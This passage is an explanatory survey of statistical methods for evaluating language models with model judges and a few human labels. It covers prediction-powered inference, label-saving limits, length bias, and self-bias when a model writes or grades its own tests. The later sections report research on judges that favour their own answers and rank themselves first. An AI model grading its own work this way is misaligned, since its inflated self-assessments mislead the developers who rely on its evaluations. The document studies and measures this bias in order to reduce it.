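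*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) introduces R-AutoEval+, a method whose guarantee avoids that weakness. It treats certification as a series of bets. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, one human-labelled item at a time, that the model's failure rate is below the limit. If the rate is above the limit, the bets lose money on average, and the chance of turning one unit into ten is at most 10%. A developer who reaches ten units can therefore certify the model with at most a 10% risk of error.

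Each bet combines one human-labelled item with a batch of items that only the judge has graded, as in prediction-powered inference. R-AutoEval+ splits the money among several versions of the bet, which give the judge different weights from 0 to 1, and moves more money to the versions that have done well so far. In a simulation, the preferred weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 for one that was right 90%, and near 0 for one that was right 70%.

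Park and colleagues used R-AutoEval+ to find the smallest compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lost at most 10% of its performance on trivia questions. With a good judge, R-AutoEval+ found smaller acceptable models than either human labels alone or a version that always relied fully on the judge. With a heavily compressed judge, it did about as well as human labels alone. The proof that R-AutoEval+ never needs more human labels than those two alternatives applies only when the developer demands a very low risk of error.

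### Accepting a small bias

The error-rate method would be much more powerful if the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly. In the 35% example, the judge could then fail up to 23.1% of replies instead of 19.7%, and the assistant would pass easily. Nobody knows the rates exactly, but a developer may be able to rule out implausible values.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to correct a model judge's scores with a few human labels. The method finds the failure rate and the two judge error rates that best fit all the data, while keeping each error rate within a range. By default, this range is a 75% credible interval from the human-labelled sample, so it narrows as more labels are added. Without these limits, the method would be about as precise in large samples as weighted prediction-powered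 inference.

The limits reduce variance but add some bias. On real data, they lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

If the true error rates lie outside the fixed limits, however, more data won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, most of the bias comes from wrong assumptions about how often the judge fails good replies. At a 2% failure rate, such a mistake biases the estimate 49 times as much as an equally large mistake about how often the judge catches bad replies. The method is a reasonable choice for an internal estimate from 50 labels, but a developer who has to defend the result to a regulator would be better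 off with an unbiased method.

### Which items people should label

The correction works only if the human-labelled items are a random sample of the population the score is meant to describe. If staff grade only the conversations that led to complaints, they measure the judge's bias on those conversations and apply it to all of them. Boyeau and colleagues derive an adjusted version for cases where the labelled inputs have a different mix from the rest, but the standard confidence intervals no longer hold.

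Some methods choose which items people label instead of sampling them at random. *Metric Match* does this to estimate how well a judge agrees with people, rather than to estimate a pass rate. It picks a subset on which several models agree with the judge about as much as they do on the full set, and people label that subset. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random sampling, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Chatbot arenas may also use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to that case, which most earlier versions don't cover.

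Developers also need to keep the labelled sample separate from the data they use to improve the judge. If they adjust the judge's prompt after reading where it disagrees with the human labels, the judge will do better on those items than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo considers even informal adjustments of this kind cheating.

The human labels must also be right, because the corrected estimate converges on the value those labels would give. If the support company used its regular annotators' labels instead of its experts', the correction would give a more precise version of the annotators' estimate, which was about five points too low. No statistical check on those labels alone would reveal the error. A small sample with expert labels is therefore often better than a large one with ordinary labels.

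### When to collect new labels

A new version of the evaluated model can change the judge's bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when developers reuse an old correction. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did considerably better with Qwen's. Mistral's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen.

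When the error-rate correction used the same rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded the true difference. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal, separate labels worked well, while shared error rates again produced a false winner.

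The same applies when the traffic changes, for example because a bank starts offering its card assistant in another country. The old correction may still be right, but the developer needs new labels to check. A developer who updates a model every week therefore has to collect human labels repeatedly.

### Corrected grades on invented inputs

Prediction-powered inference corrects errors in the model's grades but does not correct the inputs. If a model writes the questions and people grade a random sample of the answers, the corrected score is an unbiased estimate of how well the system answers model-written questions.

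Adding real questions to the human-labelled sample doesn't solve this. The Warsaw chatbot's search scored 89.6% on generated questions and 52.7% on student questions. Suppose a perfect judge checks the results, people label a sample of student questions, and the generated questions make up the large judge-only set. Because the judge never errs, the correction is zero, and the unweighted estimate is 89.6%. With a smaller λ, the estimate would move towards 52.7%, but would reach it only at λ = 0, when the generated questions have no influence.

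The method therefore needs many real inputs without labels, which Park and colleagues list as a limitation of their version. Companies with a working product usually have these because they record far more conversations than anyone can grade, but a developer with no users yet does not. Generated inputs may still help test groups missing from the real data, though a score on them needs separate evidence that real people in those groups would ask similar things.

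## How many human labels can a model judge save?

In the support example, a judge that graded 10,000 replies made 200 human grades worth about 325. If it graded a million replies, the figure would rise only to about 330, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between the judge's grades and the human ones. The sample efficiency factor can't exceed

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and ground-truth scores.

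Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this formula into a planning rule. A study that would need n human labels without a judge still needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with one. If ρ² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human labels without a judge needs 65 when the judge grades 2,000 items, and at least 60 however many it grades.

### The factor-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked how high the factor can go when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. Developers face this situation whenever they test a new model that may be better than all existing ones.

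They first proved that weighted prediction-powered inference is the best possible unbiased method for pass-or-fail scores, provided that the human-labelled sample is random and the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The factor is then at most two, so the developer still needs at least half the human labels.

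Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge correctly grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It passes 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and it fails 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so an answer it fails is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is about 1.6, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's grades give an estimate about as precise as 164 human labels alone.

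Other judges can have the same 90% agreement rate with this model and be more or less useful.

| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Average proxy score | ρ² | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Equally accurate on right and wrong answers | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Fails every wrong answer | 89% | 0% | 80% | 0.44 | 1.8 |

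The judge that passes every answer gives the developer no information. The judge that fails every wrong answer saves the most labels, although its bias is just as large, ten points in the other direction. The correction can remove a bias of any size, but it can't get information from grades that don't vary with the quality of the answers.

The last judge in the table is the best possible under the theorem's conditions. If the model's true score is b, the variance of the ground-truth scores is b(1 − b). A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model leaves an unexplained variance of at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing the total variance by this minimum gives a maximum factor of 2b, which is 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time and approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

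A better judge can save more labels. If it makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge with a fifth as many mistakes as the model could therefore cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to ten, though most judges would fall short of their limit.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

Even an unbiased judge may save no human labels. If the judge passed a random 90% of the answers in the example, its average would be exactly right and its agreement rate would be 82%, but ρ² would be zero. The developer couldn't rely on that average without checking it, and checking it would take as many human labels as measuring the score directly.

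High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. At 85% agreement, GPT-4's rate on MT-Bench without ties, a judge is certain to rank two assistants correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Suppose assistant A gives good replies 80% of the time and assistant B 55%. If the judge's only mistakes are failing good replies from A and passing bad ones from B, it scores A at 65% and B at 70%.

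Real judges rarely err in this worst-case way. But leading models often differ by only a few points, and to guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, a judge would have to agree with human labels more than 99% of the time on both.

A judge with low agreement can also rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes didn't favour any of them.

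Arawjo simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. On rating scales, the risk of finding a difference between equally good systems was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but at a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81, the tests still gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

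Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a different measure for choosing a judge, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad ones. A judge that passes everything therefore scores 50%. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the gap it measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates (TPR − FPR), and balanced accuracy rises with that difference. In one example where 8.3% of replies broke a safety rule, a judge with 90% ordinary accuracy preserved 49% of the true gap, while one with 85% preserved 61%.

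Balanced accuracy is an improvement, but the judge that scores higher on it can still save fewer labels. In the researchers' other example, one judge has a balanced accuracy of 61% and the other 60%, but ρ², calculated from the same counts, is 0.12 for the first and 0.17 for the second. A developer who plans to correct the scores should therefore compare judges by ρ².

### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

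The reversal at the start, where a model-written answer key put an 85% model above a 90% one, follows a general rule. On any yes-or-no test where every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right, the best model ranks last when scored against the judge's answers.

Real models don't satisfy this condition exactly, but it is a reasonable approximation, because a better model usually gets right most of the questions that a weaker one does. Dorner and colleagues illustrated the effect with GPT-4, which answered 84% of MMLU correctly. They corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create imaginary models 5 and 10 points better. GPT-4's labels ranked the improved versions in reverse order. A perfect set of answers would have scored 84% against those labels, while GPT-4's own answers would have scored 100%.

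Human labels can restore the correct order, but this kind of judge barely reduces the number needed. When the evaluated model is strictly better on yes-or-no questions, ρ² is at most 1/9 and the factor at most 1.125. For the 80% key and the 90% model, the factor is only about 1.01. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the key marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct, but only 89% of its right ones.

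### The MMLU and MT-Bench experiments

Dorner and colleagues then used real answers to calculate the largest possible factor for many pairs of judge and model. For MMLU, they replaced the official answers with the judge's own. The factor stayed below two except when 2024 flagship models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem's condition doesn't hold in that case, because the judge's agreement rate is much higher than the evaluated model's score.

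The factor was often well below two, and it stayed below two in some cases the theorem doesn't cover. GPT-4 was better than Llama 3 70B but still couldn't double the value of the human labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model tested, Palmyra-X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

For MT-Bench, the researchers used GPT-4's verdicts as the proxy scores and the majority vote of human experts as the ground truth. The factor came close to two for some of the six evaluated models but never reached it. They discarded every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 called a tie, which probably made GPT-4 look more useful than it would be in practice.

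These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the evaluated model. A late-2026 judge could save many more labels when grading a 2024 model. But when it grades a model that is as good at the task as the judge is at grading, it can still at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Easier grading, confidence scores and stratified samples

The most promising way past the limit is to make grading easier than the task. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. People judged 72% of the answers correct. The judge could compare each answer with an official one and agreed with them 88.3% of the time, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold.

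| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These figures give a ρ² of about 0.57 and a factor of about 2.3. The judge was useful even though it scored GPT-4o almost ten points too low, mainly by failing correct answers that were not specific enough.

Grading against a reference is even easier when the answers are short and numerical. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 was given the correct answers to a set of exam problems, and it agreed with a rule-based grader on 99.31% of more than 70,000 attempts. But a developer testing a model on problems that nobody has solved has no answer key to give the judge. Judges without a reference also tend to accept too many wrong answers, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes, and judges with one reject correct answers that the reference leaves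 out.

A judge can also give its confidence instead of a yes or no. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that their judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each MMLU answer the evaluated model had chosen. This consistently raised the factor, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. They proved a similar factor-two limit for confidence scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

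Stratified sampling divides the test into groups, such as exam subjects, and samples each one separately. It might help because a judge that is weaker overall than the model it judges may still be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on MMLU's 57 subjects, the factor was higher in most subjects than for the whole test, but it never reached two. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B.

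A developer can also assign more of the human labels to the groups where the judge is least reliable. Kim calculates that this needs up to 12.9% fewer labels than sampling evenly when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is only about 2%.

The current version of Dorner and colleagues' paper claims optimality only when the labels are drawn at random in advance. Its proof does not cover methods that use earlier results to decide what people label next, as in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. It also does not cover the method of Shen and colleagues, which accepts a small bias and assumes limits on the judge's error rates.

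### Results with newer judges

In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 judge-graded items, the factor averaged about 1.6 at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 at 0.6. When ρ² was below 0.2, the benefit could almost disappear, so he advises using the human labels alone or improving the judge.

Recent judges fall on both sides of these thresholds. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4's scores for communication skills correlated at 0.759 with the average human rating, which gives a factor of about 2.4. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 as the best of several judges using the same ratings, so the figure may be slightly too high.

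*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of chatbot behaviour from a group of LLM judges with ratings from people. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a response was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Correlations of this size would reduce the number of human labels needed by factors of about 1.6 and 1.02. The researchers had chosen responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to increase correlations, so the judges would probably save fewer labels on an ordinary sample.

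A better model doesn't guarantee a much better factor, because the factor also depends on which quality is being graded. Before Dorner and colleagues' paper, published applications of prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues applied an earlier form of the method to automatic measures such as BLEU and saved only about 10% of the labels.

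Adding judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, mostly on tasks where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even a panel of 32 was worth about two votes on similar tasks.

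### Correcting for length without human labels

Even with a good judge, people still have to do much of the work, so developers may try to remove a known bias without any human labels. A common method is to estimate how much the judge favours long answers and subtract that preference from the scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that developers can't work out the size of this preference from comparisons between answers.

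Suppose a judge compares a long answer with a short one many times and picks the long one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this same rate whether the long answer is one point better and the judge has no preference for length, or the two answers are equally good and the judge gives the long one a one-point bonus for length.

The problem remains with any number of answers. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length and c the judge's preference for length. The model then predicts the verdict from

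(θ_A − θ_B) + c(x_A − x_B).

Verdicts alone can't determine c, because adding δx to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. A developer can, however, measure a judge's preference for the first answer by swapping the order of the answers.

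Software that reports a length-corrected score must therefore rely on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. The correction works when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built test sets in which added length carried no information, and the correction raised the share of best answers that five inexpensive judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all the best answers without it, but GPT-5.1 was tested on only three of the sets and Opus on only one.

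Correcting for length makes the ranking worse when longer answers really are better. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, the share of top answers found fell from 58% to 52%. Nectar is weaker evidence because its rankings come from GPT-4, which may itself favour long answers.

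Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. A developer can present the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the presentation. The developer can instead use a small set of trusted comparisons, made by people or a stronger judge, to check whether the correction improves the results. With ten trusted comparisons, this check never passed a harmful correction in the experiments, but it passed a helpful one only 34% of the time. With 40 comparisons, it passed a helpful one 59% of the time.

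Telling the judge to ignore presentation creates a different problem. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) paired plain answers with versions that had the same content plus source labels and other citation formatting. On one set, GPT-5.5 preferred the formatted version 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions suppressed this preference but also made judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality. In one group of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step in the evidence. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of those pairs, while judges under strict instructions called many of them ties.

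Zhao and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two model calls. The first removed the citation formatting and kept the substance, and the second compared the cleaned-up answers. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, but each comparison required an extra call.

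## Do models score higher on tests they wrote or graded themselves?

Suppose a model writes the answer key for a 100-question test and gets 10 answers wrong. If it gives the same answers when it takes the test, it scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A second model answers 95 questions correctly, including the 10 that the first model got wrong. Under this key, those 10 correct answers count as mistakes, along with the second model's 5 real mistakes. It therefore scores 85%, 15 points below the first model, even though its true accuracy is 5 points higher.

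In Dorner and colleagues' example, a model-written key ranked two other models in the wrong order. When the model that wrote the key also takes the test, every mistake in the key counts in its favour.

A person could correct this comparison by checking only the 15 questions on which the two models disagree. The models give the same answers to the other 85, so those questions add the same amount to both true scores. The rival is right on 10 of the 15 and the first model on 5, which restores the rival's five-point lead. This check shows which model is better but not how good either one is, because both could be wrong on many of the other 85.

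Self-bias can arise even though real models don't always give the same answer twice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that models in a group will on average match their own answers at least as often as answers drawn from the whole group. Suppose that on a question with two options, one model chooses A 80% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. The first matches its own earlier answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the second with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. They match each other's answers only 44% of the time.

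The result holds on average but not for every model. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% matches 52% of its own answers but would match 60% of the answers from a model that always chooses A.

### How large is the advantage?

Yuan and colleagues compared how seven models did on tests they had written themselves and on human-written ones. Raw scores wouldn't reveal self-bias, because a model may simply write easy questions. The researchers therefore divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and defined self-bias as

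(relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test).

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 69% on a human-written test, where they average 60%. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.15, so its self-bias is 0.10.

The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, where the human-written test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these figures would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

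Some models did relatively badly on generated tests in general, probably because the human-written questions had leaked into their training data. A statistical check found signs of leaks for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Leaks distort the figures for individual models but not the averages. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any human-written test must average 1.

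Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Source of self-bias | How they measured it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions reworded by the model, with the original answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |

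Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the total self-bias, by about a third in mathematics, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The experiment on question domain should have used human annotators, but they were too expensive, so it used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as the two other OpenAI models in the study, the figure for question domain may include some of the wrong-label effect.

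The ranking of the causes is still fairly convincing, because wrong labels lead by a wide margin and the researchers measured them without o3-mini. The ranking also makes self-bias a less likely explanation for the OpenAI models' gains on GPT-4 Turbo's reading questions in Gill and colleagues' study. Human annotators answered those questions, so the key could contain GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes only if the annotators made them too.

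### Mixing tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues' four-step remedy has several models write tests, alters the questions to weaken each cause of self-bias, and combines the results.

1. Each model lists ways in which the questions should vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. Every model then reads all the lists and takes the best ideas from them, so its questions are less likely to cover only the subjects it would have chosen itself.
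2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
3. All the models answer the question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final reference answer.
4. A program combines the tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the others. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's combined score. It then measures how closely the scores on each test correlate with the combined scores, adjusts the weights, and repeats this until they stop changing.

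The researchers tried this on three tasks with two methods of writing questions. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Most of the reduction came from combining the tests. In one mathematics experiment, the first three steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. This is roughly what dilution would produce, because when five models contribute equally, each has written a fifth of the test. With three models, adjusting the weights made almost no difference.

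The remedy left most of the wrong reference answers in place. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of the reference answers in mathematics were right before the changes to the questions and 89.2% afterwards. The remaining mistakes no longer favoured one model so strongly, which makes a comparison between the contributors fairer. However, a model still loses marks when its answer is right and the reference answer is wrong, and mixing does not correct mistakes that all the contributors make.

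The weights have a similar weakness because they favour tests that agree with the majority. If one model wrote a better test than the others, the program could give it less weight for disagreeing with them. For comparing several models, the method is still a clear improvement over using one model's test, and it needs only about 30% more tokens.

### Writing and grading the same test

Many tests have no answer key, so the model that creates such a test can gain an advantage only through the inputs or the grades. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this case with machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. The prompts came from Pombal and colleagues' work on fully automatic tests and asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. All three models translated every text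 into English, and the model that had written a text also graded its translations.

Each model ranked its own translations first on average across the four languages. Claude came first on its own test and last on the other two models' tests. At most one of the three models can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests ranked the wrong model first.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effects of writing and grading separately. They isolated the effect of writing by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of grading by using human-written texts from a public collection. The table shows self-bias as how many places higher a model ranked, on average, when it did the writing or grading itself than when the other two models did.

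| Model | Wrote the texts | Graded the translations | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

For all three models, self-bias was significantly larger when the model both wrote and graded the texts than when it only wrote them. The researchers conclude that the two sources of bias compound. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, self-bias was larger still when they only graded. The grading experiment used different texts, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others, but there is little evidence, except in Claude's case, that writing the texts adds much to a grader's bias. A developer who can replace the model in only one of the two roles should probably replace it as grader.

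The size of these figures depends on the baseline used, the average ranking by the other two models. Suppose three translators are equally good. X grades fairly, so it gives each an average rank of 2. Y and Z always put themselves first and divide the other places fairly, so each gives X an average rank of 2.5. X's measured self-bias is then half a place, even though X grades fairly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other models may be biased and describe their measure as relative. It probably exaggerates how much each model favours itself. But the exaggeration can't explain why all three models ranked themselves first, because a fair grader would do that only if it was the best.

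### Why writing the inputs helps

Some of the advantage came from models avoiding difficult texts. The original prompt asked for a text and a reference translation, and a model producing both may choose something it can translate. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts was 2.73 with that prompt and 8.49 when the prompt asked only for the text. Claude's scores hardly differed, at 3.89 and 4.07. Self-bias persisted in Bemba and Aymara, the languages Xu and colleagues examined more closely, even when the models wrote only the texts.

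Another possible cause is repetition. Models that are weak in Bemba or Aymara tend to reuse a few phrases, which differ from model to model. In one extreme case, an Aymara text by Gemini about mobile phones repeats the word for "activities" dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a normal English sentence ending with "various other activities". At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, but in none of Claude's.

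Xu and colleagues suggest that a model repairs its own broken texts better than its rivals do, but the evidence is weak. The published percentages imply that, of 89 broken texts by Gemini, Gemini's translations removed the repetition in 12, GPT-4.1's in 8 and Claude's in 5. These differences are too small to explain much. Claude also had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and graded the test, even though it wrote no broken texts.

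Self-bias is more strongly connected with language skill. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, their self-bias never exceeded 0.15 of a place, positive or negative. When they wrote in Bemba or Aymara and translated into English, it reached 0.62. The languages were the same, so the difference probably arose because the models could write varied English but not varied Bemba.

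To reduce repetition, the researchers measured how much each text resembled the same model's other texts. Their measure, chrF@K, is based on chrF, which scores how many short sequences of characters two texts share. A text's chrF@K is the average of its five highest chrF scores against the model's other texts. A developer can then generate 200 texts and keep the 50 with the lowest averages.

When the models only wrote the texts, all three showed significantly less self-bias on the most varied quarter of the texts than on the most repetitive quarter. The improvement over a random quarter, which represents the ordinary sample a developer would otherwise use, was only 0.04 of a place for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for Claude. When the models also graded the translations, filtering for variety reduced Gemini's self-bias from 0.34 to 0.25 but left the other two almost unchanged.

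### Does the problem disappear in English?

Most developers don't test in Bemba, so it matters whether these results carry over to languages that models know well. The translation scores can't settle this because they are too close to the maximum. From Chinese to English, each model again gave itself the highest average grade, but by no more than 0.05 points on a six-point scale. The models had little room to raise their own grades above the others, so the small difference doesn't show that they graded fairly.

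Xu and colleagues also had the models write chat prompts and grade the replies. In English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it, almost as much as in Bemba. The paper nonetheless describes self-bias in English and Korean as close to zero. Gemini's self-bias was 0.39 in Bemba and 0.02 in English, so writing and grading in a familiar language greatly reduced self-bias for Gemini but made little difference for GPT-4.1.

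The results were more encouraging when the three models tested weaker ones. All three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third on Bemba prompts. None of the ranked models wrote or graded the test, and their performance differed enough that small biases did not change the order.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Researchers have studied self-preference in judges for longer than self-bias in generated tests. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 to choose between two summaries of a news article, one written by the judge itself and the other by another model or a person. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

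Comparing two judges can reveal a model's preference for its own output without human labels. If GPT-4 chooses its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own over GPT-4's 60% of the time, the two shares add up to 130%. They would add up to 100% if both models applied the same standard. In the experiments, the corresponding shares added up to more than 100%.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. Versions that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly, but the researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

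The researchers got more direct evidence by labelling the summaries with their sources and then swapping the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2. Hiding the names is an obvious precaution, but it can't prevent a model from favouring a style that happens to be its own.

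These judges were also inconsistent. Reversing the order of the summaries reversed the verdict 25% of the time for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have also found it hard to separate favouritism from good judgement.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A judge that writes the better answer in 70 of 100 comparisons should choose its own answer 70 times. If it does so 80 times, at least 10 of those choices are wrong. How often a judge chooses its own answers isn't enough alone to distinguish a biased judge from a fair one that writes well.

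*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) dealt with this by using tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Models were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on problems they couldn't solve well. As in the 100-question test, a model that doesn't know the answer can't see what is wrong with its earlier attempt.

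The judge made fewer of these harmful choices when it reasoned at length before giving its verdict. That makes sense for a problem with a correct answer, because working through the problem again gives the judge a chance to find the mistake.

Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard and found that a judge model's preference for its own responses depended partly on the style of the responses and on the data used late in its training. This method avoids the cost of human labels but relies on those three models being fair. They are also fairly weak, and the researchers say that better models might give more accurate measurements.

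### Twenty judges compared

In the largest of these studies, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored all 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

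Each model then judged its own answer against an equally good one from another model. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a particular answer both times when neither was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

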